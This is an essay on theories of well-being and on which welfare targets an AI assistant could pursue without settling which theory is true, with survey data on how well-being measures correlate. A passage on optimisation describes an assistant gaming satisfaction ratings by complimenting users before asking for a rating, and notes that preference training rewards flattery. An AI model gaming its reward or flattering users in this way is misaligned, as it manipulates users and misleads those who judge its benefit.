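# Welfare targets for AI under uncertainty about which theory of well-being is true

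## What the theories of well-being disagree about and why a designer might not choose between them

Philosophers use "well-being", "welfare" and "prudential value" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. They have argued since Plato about what well-being consists of, and the question now matters in practice because people ask AI systems for help with their friendships, habits, careers and plans. A company that wants its system to benefit users, and not merely please them, needs some view of what benefits a person. It could build on the theory it finds most convincing, or it could look for aims that are worth pursuing whichever theory is true.

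Well-being is what is good for someone, which is only one kind of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness is also distinct from well-being. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, describes Korva, a student who loves meat and comes to believe that eating it is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and lets her health slip. If she keeps eating it, she lives comfortably and rarely thinks about it. If she is right that eating meat is wrong, the first life is morally better, but the second is better for her.

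Some things are good for a person in themselves, and others only because of what they lead to. Winning the lottery, for example, does a person no good if they immediately lose the money in a foolish investment. Heathwood tests whether something is good in itself by imagining two cases that differ only in that thing and asking whether the person is better off in one of them. In one example, Giles is in a coma and will die in two days. In the first case his body is otherwise in perfect health, and in the second one kidney works slightly less well. Heathwood finds Giles no better off in the first case, and concludes that health is good only as a means. However, the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), an overview from a research group that compares ways of raising well-being, names health among the classic entries on lists of things good in themselves. A designer can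 often leave that question open, because health brings enjoyment, helps people get what they want and makes achievement possible. An assistant that protects its user's health therefore usually does them good on either view.

### Three families of theory

Most philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families, following Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

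Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, and suffering the only thing bad. Pleasure here includes enjoying a novel or a friend's company as well as food and sex. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could improve a person's life if that person never felt its effects. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that would give its user any experience, indistinguishable from the real thing, for life. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be good for almost anyone. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 76.9 per cent of the academic philosophers surveyed said they would not enter the machine and 13.3 per cent said they would. This result probably overstates the case against hedonism, since someone might refuse out of duty to other people (to set such duties aside,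 the Happier Lives Institute suggests imagining oneself as the last person alive). Hedonists also reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so an attachment to real novels and real friends may be a useful habit but poor evidence about what is good in itself.

Desire theorists can explain what goes wrong in the experience machine. The man in the tank wanted to write a novel, and he only had the experience of writing one. On their view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so each person sets the standard for their own life. But people can want things that do them no good. Parfit imagines an injection that gives no pleasure but leaves its recipient, every morning, with an extremely strong desire for another, and a free supply to satisfy it. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the addict gains a great deal.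 Parfit responds by counting only "global" desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of it, and most people would globally prefer not to be addicts.

Another repair is to count only the desires people would have if they knew the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan monk, raised in a monastery, who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside because he has no conception of either life. An informed-desire theorist can say that he might be choosing badly, since he might want one of those lives if he understood it. But well-informed people can still have strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and wants above all to count blades of grass. A consistent informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for this person, which many readers cannot accept.

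Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. This kind of theory seems to get the order of explanation right, since people want to write a good novel because they think it worth doing, and hardly ever the reverse. The usual objection is that a person may be indifferent to a listed good. Heathwood describes Ira, a happy and solitary man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people told him he should. He got nothing from them, and after letting them lapse he wondered why he had waited so long. Heathwood thinks it clear that they did him no good. A defender can answer that friendship consists partly in liking one's friends, in which case Ira never had any.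 That answer fails for knowledge, which Fletcher's list omits. Heathwood also describes a student who dutifully learns medieval Japanese history, takes no interest in it and never finds a use for it.

Two views common among psychologists have no obvious place in this scheme. Life-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when the person living it judges that it does. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defends such a theory as a rival to the usual three, but Plant (2020) argues in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* that it is indistinguishable from the global desire theory. Plant also objects that if people choose the standards for their own lives, they can do very well by wanting only what is trivially easy, such as having hair. Aristotelian or "eudaimonist" theorists identify well-being with the good exercise of human capacities, above all reason and virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia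 classifies their views as objective-list theories, though they often add that the items belong on the list because they perfect human nature. Parfit also suggests a hybrid theory, in which what is good for someone may be to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to, with neither the activity nor the desire having much value alone.

Fletcher separates theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. For comparison, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, and divine-command theory explains what makes an act wrong. A hedonist and a desire theorist can both recommend an evening with friends but give different reasons for it. Their advice differs only if a person still wants such evenings but no longer enjoys them. Much of the disagreement about well-being is of this kind, and it is hard to notice when people want and enjoy the same things and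 those things are worthwhile.

### Three lives

The theories can disagree when pleasure, satisfied desires and other proposed goods do not go together. For example, a man of forty has an undemanding job and spends his evenings watching television, in reliably good spirits. He once showed promise as a cellist but does not miss it. A hedonist would judge his life good, as would someone who counts actual desires, since the man wants little and has it. Someone who counts informed desires would also ask whether he would want to return to the cello if he could properly picture the life he gave up. An objective-list theorist would count his pleasure as good but find little else of value in his life.

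The second life belongs to an ascetic who lives alone by a strict rule of fasting, work and prayer. He wants exactly this life and is satisfied when he reviews it, but he feels almost no enjoyment and would be troubled if he did. Fletcher mentions a similar figure, who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul or angering his deity, and points out that a hedonist must still think pleasure would be good for him. To a hedonist, the ascetic's life contains almost nothing good for him. A desire theorist would say his life is going very well, unless his desire for it rests on a mistake. For example, if there is no deity to anger, an informed ascetic might want something else. On Fletcher's list of goods, he may have virtue and self-respect, but he lacks friendship and has little pleasure. How well his life is going then depends on how much each item counts, which Fletcher deliberately leaves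 open.

The third person is a genius who has changed her field. Her colleagues are fond of her and her students carry on her methods. But she never solved the one problem she set out to solve, thinks little of everything else she did, and is miserable most days. She has neither pleasure nor the thing she wanted, so only an objective-list theorist is likely to rate her life highly, and even that theorist would rate it lower for the lack of happiness. Parfit reports that Freud refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. A desire theorist can say that Freud, unlike the genius, fared well, because he had the state of mind he preferred.

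Assistants built on different theories would treat these people very differently. An assistant built on hedonism would leave the underachiever in peace and try to relax the ascetic's rule, while one built on an objective-list theory would find the underachiever a cello teacher.

### Why a designer might decline to choose

Designers of AI assistants cannot wait for the debate over well-being to be settled, because more than one billion people already use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) in *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that users increasingly consult these systems about their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals.

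Having no theory is not neutral either. Developers train most assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two replies they prefer, which amounts to a crude desire theory that covers only one conversational turn. Anderson and colleagues argue that such training rewards flattery and validation, and they want providers to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. They decline to commit to a single philosophical doctrine, but they name outcomes to aim at, including less regret, progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs. A hedonist might fairly object that accurate beliefs don't belong on the list if they make nobody happier.

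The dispute does not look close to an end. Parfit remarked that people who had thought about the question "disagreed so fundamentally", and Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, sees no agreement coming, though he thinks there is less to disagree about in public policy than in philosophy. Of the nearly one thousand philosophers who answered Bourget and Chalmers's question about well-being, 53.2 per cent accepted or leaned toward an objective list, 18.6 per cent desire satisfaction, 12.7 per cent hedonism or a related view, and 20.1 per cent some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). The majority for an objective list gives a designer little to build on, because objective-list theorists have no agreed list, let alone agreed weights, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the spread of opinion is a guide to the truth. Philosophers also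 seldom change their minds. Among people who took both the 2009 and the 2020 survey, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points, although well-being was not one of the repeated questions.

If designers choose the wrong theory, a widely used assistant will repeat the error in millions of lives. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that training a system toward a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it should serve, and that steering users by hidden values is paternalistic even when the motive is kind. The worry about paternalism would remain even if designers chose the right theory. An ascetic could still object that he never accepted the theory on which the assistant was trying to cheer him up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone may believe that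 only a few refined pursuits do people good and also that nobody may push those pursuits on anyone. Proving one theory would therefore not settle how the assistant may act on it. But Laukkonen and colleagues concede that designers cannot avoid a normative choice where values flatly oppose each other.

What designers do have is firmer knowledge of causes. Heathwood observes that nobody seriously disputes that longevity, health, peace and safety promote well-being, however much philosophers dispute why, and the Happier Lives Institute adds that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. A designer without a settled theory could follow any of six strategies:

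- Promote the goods that every mainstream theory counts as a part, a cause or a sign of well-being, which the philosopher Tim Taylor calls markers.
- Weigh the theories, giving each an influence in proportion to how likely it is to be true.
- Supply means, such as income, free time and skills, that help with almost any plan of life.
- Preserve people's options, so that they keep the power to change course later.
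- Prevent harms that hedonists, desire theorists and list-makers all recognise, and leave the pursuit of positive goods to the person.
- Defer to the person's own considered judgement of what is good for them.

### Ten free hours

An everyday case can test these strategies. Ruth works full time and asks an assistant to plan her ten free hours a week, one on each weekday evening and five on Sunday. She now spends most of them watching crime series. She has thought of seeing more of an old friend who lives across town, taking up running, and finishing an Italian course she has twice abandoned. She is in ordinary health, no emergency is likely, and nobody else depends on how she spends the time.

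Sunday lunch with her friend belongs in Ruth's plan whichever theory is true, because she enjoys her friend's company and wants more of it, and most objective lists include friendship. Her evenings are harder to plan. A hedonist would compare how she feels while watching the crime series and while studying irregular verbs, and how each affects her mood later, and might well keep the series. A desire theorist has to decide between what she wants at nine in the evening and what she wants for her life, which includes speaking Italian. An objective list theorist would count learning Italian as an achievement even if she came to find it dull. Because the plan covers only ten hours, people who agree on all the activities can still disagree about how many hours to give each one.

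## Listing the goods that every mainstream theory can accept

Ruth's Sunday lunch is good for her whichever theory is true, and many philosophers believe the same holds for most of what matters in ordinary life. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being results, think the theories overlap so much that their practical advice would hardly change whichever one were true. They point out that people mostly want things that objective-list theorists think worthwhile, are usually happier when they get what they want, and come to want more of whatever has felt good. These are only tendencies, and technology could weaken them. Engineers who could keep people in passive bliss for life would need to know whether hedonism is true before offering it to anyone. The Happier Lives Institute treats the extent of practical disagreement as an empirical question. To answer it, researchers would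 need a valid measure for each theory and then compare how far the measures differ.

In a chapter of *Well-Being in Contemporary Society*, edited by Søraker, van der Rijt and colleagues (2015), Tim Taylor compares theories of well-being in pairs to try to identify the goods they share. He argues that governments mostly need to know which things are good for people, while philosophers mostly argue about why. Some Aristotelians, such as Richard Kraut, hold that exercising a capacity benefits someone only if they enjoy it, so a hedonist can accept everything that Kraut counts as good. But Kraut cannot accept everything that a hedonist counts as good, such as the pleasure of loafing around. Desire theorists who count only informed desires can agree with both about many goods, because a desire whose fulfilment brings no pleasure was often based on a mistake. A few views lie outside this overlap,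 such as a pure perfectionism, considered by Thomas Hurka, on which pleasure is not good in itself and pain is not bad in itself.

### Choosing the markers

Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, turns this idea into a procedure for deciding what a government should measure. Governments that adopt one theory invite objections from people who hold another. The British statistics office used 41 measures without a theory, so it could not give a principled reason for grouping them together. Taylor proposes measuring markers. A marker must, on every mainstream theory, be part of well-being or reliably produce or indicate it in individuals. The relation can differ between theories. An objective-list theorist can count health as part of well-being and a hedonist can count it as a cause, so both can agree to measure it.

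Taylor calls a theory mainstream if it has been around long enough to face serious criticism and many people hold it, even if many others reject it. He counts five: hedonism, life-satisfaction theory, desire theory, objective-list theory and Aristotelian theory. He uses "reliably" to mean most of the time and in a variety of contexts, without setting a number. Religion, for example, tends to raise well-being, but some members of cults are much worse off for it. The words "in individuals" exclude national income, which affects people only through other things, such as their own earnings and their access to health care. Most markers also apply only if other things are equal. Close relationships count in a person's favour, but someone with many friends who is in constant pain may still have a bad life.

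Taylor selects the markers in rounds. In the first, he asks how strongly each of the five theories supports a candidate, and whether the candidate fits what most people already believe about well-being. A candidate does better if more theories count it as part of well-being rather than just a cause or sign of it. In later rounds, he also looks for evidence that a candidate correlates with the markers he has already accepted.

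| Round | Marker | Who can count it as part of well-being | Why the others can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happiness, in the sense of feeling good | Hedonists and some list-makers; some Aristotelians think it necessary | People want it, and it suggests that other things are going well |
| 1 | Physical and mental health | Many list-makers and Aristotelians | Illness causes distress and gets in the way of people's aims |
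| 2 | Life satisfaction | Life-satisfaction theorists | It is the person's own judgement of how their life is going |
| 2 | Success in central goals | Desire theorists and some list-makers | Success tends to make people happier and more satisfied |
| 2 | Supportive relationships | Some list-makers and Aristotelians | They bring happiness and help, and most people want them |
| 2 | Personal development | Aristotelians and some list-makers | Abilities help people to get what they want |
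| 3 | Leisure | Some list-makers | It gives pleasure, and many desires are about it |
| 3 | Adequate resources | Nobody | They make health and the pursuit of goals possible |
| 3 | Rewarding employment | Nobody | It can bring income, friends, skills and a sense of success |

The last round relies more on correlations than the first, which is risky because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If leisure had a correlation of 0.5 with happiness, and happiness had a correlation of 0.5 with well-being, the correlation between leisure and well-being could still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Taylor largely avoids this problem by also giving a reason why each marker should produce well-being. He regards the list as provisional and says a case could be made for adding autonomy and self-respect.

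### Health, relationships and goals under each theory

Health is perhaps the easiest good for all five theories to accept. Hedonists value it because illness hurts, and they would count depression as low well-being in its own right. Life-satisfaction theorists value it because poor health is a major source of dissatisfaction, although some people adapt to illness or disability and do well. Desire theorists can value it because people want it and need it for much else that they want. Many objective-list theorists include it, and Aristotelians tend to see it as part of human flourishing or a condition for it.

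Relationships fit the mainstream theories almost as well. Some objective lists include them, and an Aristotelian can add that humans are social by nature. For the other three theories, Taylor argues that relationships help bring about what each theory counts as good. Good relationships make people happier and soften the effect of misfortunes, married people tend to report more happiness and satisfaction as well as better health, and friends help each other get what they want. However, he counts only "supportive" relationships, which give the person some benefit such as companionship or comfort. Ira, the solitary man who got nothing from his friendships, had no supportive ones, so an assistant that followed the list would not tell him to keep his friendships up. An objective-list theorist who thinks friendship is good for everyone, including Ira, would find this marker narrower than the good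 they had in mind.

The fit is weaker for success in central goals. Desire theorists count it as part of well-being, but Taylor concedes that it suits hedonists and Aristotelians less well. Someone may struggle unhappily for decades to reach a goal, and a hedonist would have to weigh that unhappiness against any happiness the success brought. Aristotelians care about developing human capacities, and people can reach some goals without developing any. Rawls's mathematician, for example, succeeds whenever he finishes counting the blades of grass in a lawn. Taylor answers that achieving goals generally makes people happier, and that people with developed abilities achieve more of them, "at least to some extent". That is a modest claim for a marker that is supposed to be reliable on every theory. Because Taylor sets no threshold for reliability, neither he nor a hedonist who rejects this marker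 could prove whether it is reliable enough.

### When a sign becomes a target

Taylor made his list for measuring well-being, and he warns against using all of it to decide what to promote. Suppose that people who smile often are better off than people who don't, but that smiling has no effect on anything else that matters. A government could then learn about well-being by counting smiles. But giving people a drug that makes them smile by acting on their facial nerves would not make them better off, and it would make the count uninformative.

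This matters more for an AI system that optimises than for a statistics office. The office only observes, so if smiles turn out to be a poor sign of well-being, it publishes a misleading report. An optimising system looks for the actions that raise its score the most, and it is often easier to produce a sign of well-being than well-being itself. An assistant rewarded for high satisfaction ratings might learn to ask for a rating just after paying a compliment, or to talk people into expecting less of their lives. The more actions a system can try, the more likely it is to find one that raises its score without improving anyone's well-being.

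Hersch similarly argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that unless someone claims a causal link between an indicator and well-being, there is no reason to expect the correlation to survive once policy makers act on it. Economists call a general form of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a policy can change the behaviour behind the statistics that justified it. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*. Researchers used the weather outside the windows of a telecoms company's call centres to show that workers in a good mood are more productive. But if managers then tried to cheer the workers up, the workers might see a ploy to get more out of them and slack off. When officials made long-term unemployed people attend training in positive attitudes, the training demoralised them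 further.

A designer choosing a welfare target (the state of affairs a system should bring about or protect for a person's sake) therefore needs a stricter test than Taylor's. The target should be a part or a cause of well-being on every mainstream theory, not merely a sign of it. Health, supportive relationships, personal development and adequate resources pass this test as Taylor describes them. Life satisfaction fails because it is only a sign on most theories that don't equate it with well-being. Success in central goals is doubtful, since Taylor describes it as only a sign for Aristotelians. Happiness is a closer case because he treats it mainly as a sign on the objective theories, but also cites evidence that happy people become healthier, which would make it a cause as well.

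### What a list of agreed goods cannot settle

Hersch doubts that anyone can give useful advice about well-being without relying on a theory of it. A theory-free account must cover well-being as a whole, give real guidance and not depend on any theory, and he argues that every attempt so far has failed to meet at least one of these requirements. He mainly targets Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius's proposal that governments should defer to people's own values about their welfare. If Haybron and Tiberius keep to matters on which all the major theories agree, he argues, their proposal is redundant, because any of those theories would give the same advice. If they go beyond those matters, they need a standard for telling when people's values are mistaken, and the only one available is a theory of well-being, which they have ruled out using.

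This argument also applies to markers, although Hersch does not aim it directly at them and even borrows the term. A hedonist could have told Ruth to look after her health and see her friend without consulting a list of markers. Nor does the list help her choose between watching a crime series and studying irregular verbs. The series counts as leisure and makes her happy, while studying the verbs counts as personal development and brings her closer to a central goal. All of these are markers, and Taylor does not rank them.

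Taylor would probably reply that he never meant to do without theories. He calls his approach theory-neutral, and his definition of a marker refers to all five theories. This is a good answer to the charge of redundancy. A designer who consulted only hedonism would get the right advice about health, but would not know that supporters of the other theories agreed, and would have no warning when the system began to pursue something only hedonists accept. Users who reject hedonism also have more reason to trust an assistant whose aims they can accept on their own grounds.

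Taylor says less about cases the list does not cover. He admits that a single theory would give a finer-grained picture of well-being, but thinks broad acceptance is worth the loss of detail. In the volume edited by Søraker and colleagues, he adds that governments deal with large numbers of people, so they can rely on what is usually good and set exceptions aside. But he also says that such generalisations should not decide what happens to a particular person who is an exception. If a vaccine benefits nearly everyone, a government has good reason to buy it, but no reason to force it on the few people it would not help.

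Hersch gives three reasons why theories of well-being should conflict less in public policy than in philosophy: governments stay out of much of private life, they deal with populations, and they can ignore far-fetched cases. The first two do not apply to personal assistants, which help particular people with their private lives. Hersch describes someone who wants to buy her spouse a birthday present but finds the search for the perfect gift extremely stressful. A desire theorist might say that buying it is good for her, and a hedonist that it is bad for her. No government needs to decide between them, because it has no business encouraging or discouraging birthday presents, but people do ask assistants to help them choose presents.

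### Endorsed veridical experiences

Hersch's own proposal relies on theories openly but tries not to favour any of them. He takes from each family the commitment that its defenders would be least willing to give up, and drops the rest. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One follows basketball because she likes ball games, another tennis because it involves no physical contact, and the third relay racing because she prefers team sports. They can agree on volleyball. Hersch takes from mental-state theories such as hedonism the claim that only experiences are part of a person's well-being, from desire theories the claim that only things the person endorses are, and from objective-list theories the claim that only things that actually occur are. Something must meet all three requirements to count, so well-being consists of endorsed veridical experiences, where "veridical"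 means true to reality. Hersch offers this as a compromise on which to base policy and does not claim that it is what well-being really is.

Hedonists and desire theorists each have to give something up. A hedonist has to accept that enjoyment based on a false belief does a person no good, and that a pleasant meal does nothing for an ascetic who disapproves of pleasure. A desire theorist has to accept that a fulfilled desire does a person no good if she never learns it was fulfilled. Hersch's example is a researcher whose work leads to the cure for a disease but who never finds out. Hersch accepts that the cure adds nothing to her well-being, though many desire theorists would say that she got exactly what she wanted.

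The objective-list theorist gives up the most. Hersch first considers requiring that something be objectively good for the person, but rejects this as circular. He then considers requiring some human excellence, which would exclude several well-known objective-list theories. He settles on requiring that the thing actually occur, which most desire theorists already accept. This requirement does not reflect the objective-list theorist's belief that some pursuits are more worthwhile than others. If the mathematician really counts the grass, notices that he is doing so and approves, the counting meets all three requirements. Hersch acknowledges that his account is close to one Sumner described, in which a person benefits from something if they desire it, it occurs and they are aware of it.

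The cases of the underachiever, the ascetic and the genius show how close the compromise is to desire theory. Under the compromise, the underachiever and the ascetic do well because they approve of the lives they lead, while the genius does badly because she thinks little of her achievements. A theorist who counted only actual desires would reach the same three verdicts.

For an assistant, the most useful part of the account is probably its requirement that experiences match reality. Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her that her Italian is nearly fluent when it isn't. She might enjoy hearing this and be glad of it, but on this account it would do her no good because it is false. However, the account does not help her choose between the crime series and the verbs if she approves of both. Hersch himself says that merely ruling options out is a low standard of guidance. He also knows of no existing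 measure that captures endorsed veridical experiences, and suggests that the best hope is an index with one component for each requirement.

### Knowing how the goods work

Even when everyone agrees that something is good for people, a designer needs to know what makes it good. Fabian and colleagues find this kind of theory missing from well-being policy. They ask for clear definitions and causal models, and say explicitly that they do not want more of the traditional philosophy of well-being, which they think is too abstract to help. Their argument is therefore compatible with a list like Taylor's, but it suggests that people could misuse almost every item on it.

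Marriage is a good example, since Taylor cites its effects as evidence for the value of relationships. Fabian and colleagues report that people who rate their own marriages as poor are much less satisfied with life than single people, while people who regard their spouse as a friend are more satisfied. If friendship accounts for most of the benefit, paying for marriage counselling might only prolong bad marriages, and helping people improve their social skills could be better. The effects of education also vary. At the lower end of the life-satisfaction scale, people with degrees tend to be more satisfied than others, but at the very top they tend to be less satisfied. Fabian and colleagues also doubt that the basketball player LeBron James, who went straight into the professional league, would have found more meaning in life by going to college first.

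They raise the same problem about "social prescribing", in which doctors refer patients to local groups and activities. An exercise group might help because exercise reduces stress, because belonging to a group is good for people, or because the others expect each member to turn up. Ruth's assistant would face this question if it suggested that she take up running. She can run alone if the benefit comes from the exercise, but if it comes from the company, she would do better to join a club or persuade her friend to run with her.

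Fabian and colleagues would let policy makers act without a full account of the causes when delay would do great harm, as with treatments for mental illness, or when the existing policy is clearly worse. Neither condition quite fits Ruth's case, but she would lose only a few evenings if her assistant guessed wrong, and after a month with the club she could tell it whether to try something else.

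## Testing whether measures of well-being rise and fall together

Taylor's list of markers rests partly on evidence that good things tend to occur together. If this tendency were strong enough, designers could build an assistant around whichever measure of well-being was easiest to collect, and it would make little difference which theory was true. Psychologists and economists have often tested how closely the measures move together. Their estimates range from a moderate relationship to near identity, and much of the difference comes from how they wrote the questions and analysed the answers.

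### Feelings, judgements and meaning

Survey measures of well-being are usually hedonic, evaluative or eudaimonic, and in 2011 the British statistics office decided to add all three kinds to a large household survey. Its hedonic questions are about feelings, such as how happy or anxious people felt yesterday. Its evaluative question is how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays. Eudaimonic measures cover meaning, growth and good functioning, and the office's eudaimonic question is how far people feel that the things they do in their lives are worthwhile.

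The correlation between two measures is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Clark (2015), in *SWB as a Measure of Individual Well-Being*, reports that life satisfaction in the British survey correlated at 0.66 with finding life worthwhile and at 0.55 with happiness yesterday, but only at −0.26 with anxiety yesterday. The weak link with anxiety is a reason to doubt that life satisfaction tracks suffering well. In a survey of about 32,000 working-age Europeans, Clark found a correlation of 0.7 between happiness and life satisfaction. Each of these correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with scales of vitality, resilience and other eudaimonic qualities.

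These figures probably understate the true relationships, because people's answers vary a little from day to day, and this random error weakens correlations. Researchers can correct for it if they know each measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. They divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.77, a raw correlation of 0.525 becomes 0.525 / √(0.93 × 0.77), or about 0.62.

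Factor analysis addresses the same problem differently. Researchers assume that several questionnaire scales reflect an unobserved quantity, or factor, and estimate it from what the scales have in common. The correlation between two such factors is called a latent correlation. If it is close to 1, the researchers may conclude that the two factors are the same.

### The case for a single factor

Gallagher, Lopez and Preacher (2009), in *The Hierarchical Structure of Well-Being*, analysed answers from 591 students and 4,032 American adults on fourteen components of well-being. Three components were hedonic (including life satisfaction), six eudaimonic and five social. Among the students, all fourteen correlated positively, but to varying degrees. Feeling part of a community correlated at 0.73 with feeling that one contributes to society, while autonomy correlated at only 0.12 with a favourable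 view of other people. Gallagher and colleagues compared models with one, two and three broad factors and preferred the one with three, which correlated with each other. Longo, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Support for a general factor of well-being*, cite the same results in favour of a single factor, because the simpler one-factor model fitted almost as well.

Later studies produced higher figures. In *Different Types of Well-Being?* (2015), Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan examined 7,617 people from seven world regions and found a latent correlation of 0.96 between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being. The correlation was above 0.90 in every region. The two factors also had similar correlations with other variables, with an average difference of 0.07.

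Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, found an even higher figure, a latent correlation of 0.98, among 517 American adults. They used confirmatory factor analysis to compare subjective well-being (life satisfaction, happiness and a lack of negative emotion) with the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. But this method usually lets each scale reflect only the factor researchers assign it to. If the relationships scale reflects both factors, the model can account for that only by raising the correlation between them. Goodman and colleagues therefore also tried an exploratory method that lets every scale reflect both factors, and the correlation fell to 0.85. The factors also no longer matched the two theories. One combined feelings, life satisfaction and relationships, and the other combined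 engagement, meaning and accomplishment.

Other researchers who used the exploratory method found much weaker relationships. In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) argue for a general factor called "h", by analogy with the "g" of intelligence research. But they acknowledge a study in which subjective, psychological and social well-being correlated at only 0.30 to 0.60. A latent correlation therefore depends on both people's answers and assumptions about which questions measure what.

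The layout of a questionnaire can also affect how strongly measures correlate. Longo and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 41,461 Europeans in which some answer scales ran from low to high and others from high to low. The latent correlation between "positive feeling" and "positive functioning" was 0.76. They suspected that careless respondents had missed the change of direction, so they gave 507 Americans nearly the same questions with one answer scale throughout, and the correlation was 0.97. The new sample differed in other ways, so the answer scales may not explain the whole difference. Using one scale throughout can also inflate a correlation, because some people tick the upper end whatever the question.

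Shared content also inflates correlations between measures. Goodman and colleagues compared two sets of measures, one with a happiness question and the other with a positive-emotion scale, and these two items correlated at 0.87. They removed both and still found a latent correlation of 0.95 between the sets, so this overlap doesn't explain their result. But many eudaimonic questionnaires also contain hedonic or evaluative items. Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale, one of the best known, includes statements about being pleased with how one's life has turned out and about daily demands getting one down. A life-satisfaction theorist could use the first to measure well-being, and a hedonist could use the second.

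### Five measures for five views

Most of these studies compared psychologists' models, which correspond only loosely to the theories philosophers defend, and none measured desire fulfilment. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) set out to fill this gap in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*. They begin with people like the underachiever, the ascetic and the genius, and ask whether people in ordinary samples also do well by one theory and badly by another.

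They first designed a measure of desire fulfilment and tried it on 252 people. Each person listed the six most important things they wanted in life and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were fulfilling each one. Their score was the average of the six ratings. People most often mentioned family, happiness, health, love, money, education and career. When 188 of them repeated the exercise two weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.78.

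Margolis and colleagues then surveyed three online samples of 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly from Britain and the United States. For hedonic well-being they asked how often people typically feel various emotions, including calm ones such as serenity. Their eudaimonia scale was about goods that philosophers tend to praise, including close relationships, wisdom and creative achievement. They also included a "Rich and Sexy" scale for goods that philosophers tend to neglect: wealth, sex, beauty and status. They used the desire measure in two of the samples. After correcting for unreliability, they pooled the results:

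| Measure | Correlation with hedonic well-being | Share of its top tenth also in the hedonic top tenth | Correlation with depression | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with open-mindedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic well-being | – | – | −0.86 | −0.74 | 0.12 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | 55% | −0.79 | −0.59 | 0.07 |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 48% | −0.68 | −0.55 | 0.07 |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 40% | −0.61 | −0.39 | 0.45 |
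| Wealth, sex, beauty and status | 0.50 | 32% | −0.57 | −0.38 | 0.21 |

The percentages are calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores have a bell-shaped distribution, and were not reported by Margolis and colleagues. Hedonic well-being and eudaimonia correlate at 0.62, so they share about 38 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Of the people in the top tenth for eudaimonia, about 40 per cent are also in the top tenth for hedonic well-being, compared with 10 per cent if the two were unrelated, and about 9 per cent are below the median for hedonic well-being. These figures assume that scores contain no measurement error. With real questionnaires, the overlap between the top tenths would be closer to a third.

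All five measures still have a lot in common. A single factor accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in them, and Margolis and colleagues accept that there is a general factor, though each measure also captures something specific. They found a much lower correlation between hedonic well-being and eudaimonia than the 0.96 in the international study, probably in part because the questions were different. The correlation was 0.76 when they measured eudaimonia with Ryff's scale, which includes items on satisfaction and mood, and 0.62 with their own scale, which they designed to leave such items out.

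They also found some support for Plant's claim that life satisfaction is hard to distinguish from the fulfilment of global desires. A single question about how satisfied people were with the fulfilment of their desires correlated at 0.93 with life satisfaction. The original desire measure correlated with it at only 0.77, so judging that one has what one wants may differ from being satisfied with that.

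The measures agree most on depression. People with depressive tendencies score lower on all five, including the one for wealth and status. The hedonic figure of −0.86 partly reflects shared content, since both scales are about low mood, but that can't easily explain −0.68 for desire fulfilment or −0.61 for eudaimonia. Anxiety is associated with much lower hedonic well-being but only moderately lower eudaimonia. Open-mindedness, which here includes curiosity and creative imagination, has almost no relationship with life satisfaction or fulfilled desires but a substantial positive one with eudaimonia, so whether open-minded people appear better off than others depends on which measure a researcher uses.

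In an earlier study, *Optimizing Well-Being*, Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff surveyed 3,032 Americans and found a raw correlation of 0.59 between subjective and psychological well-being, and a latent correlation of 0.84. When they divided each scale into thirds, 45.2 per cent of people were in different thirds on the two scales, about what a correlation of 0.59 should produce. Some of these mismatches must be errors, since several of the scales were unreliable and people near a boundary can cross it by chance. But even if the scales were perfect and the true correlation were 0.84, about 32 per cent of people would be in different thirds.

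### What people cannot report about themselves

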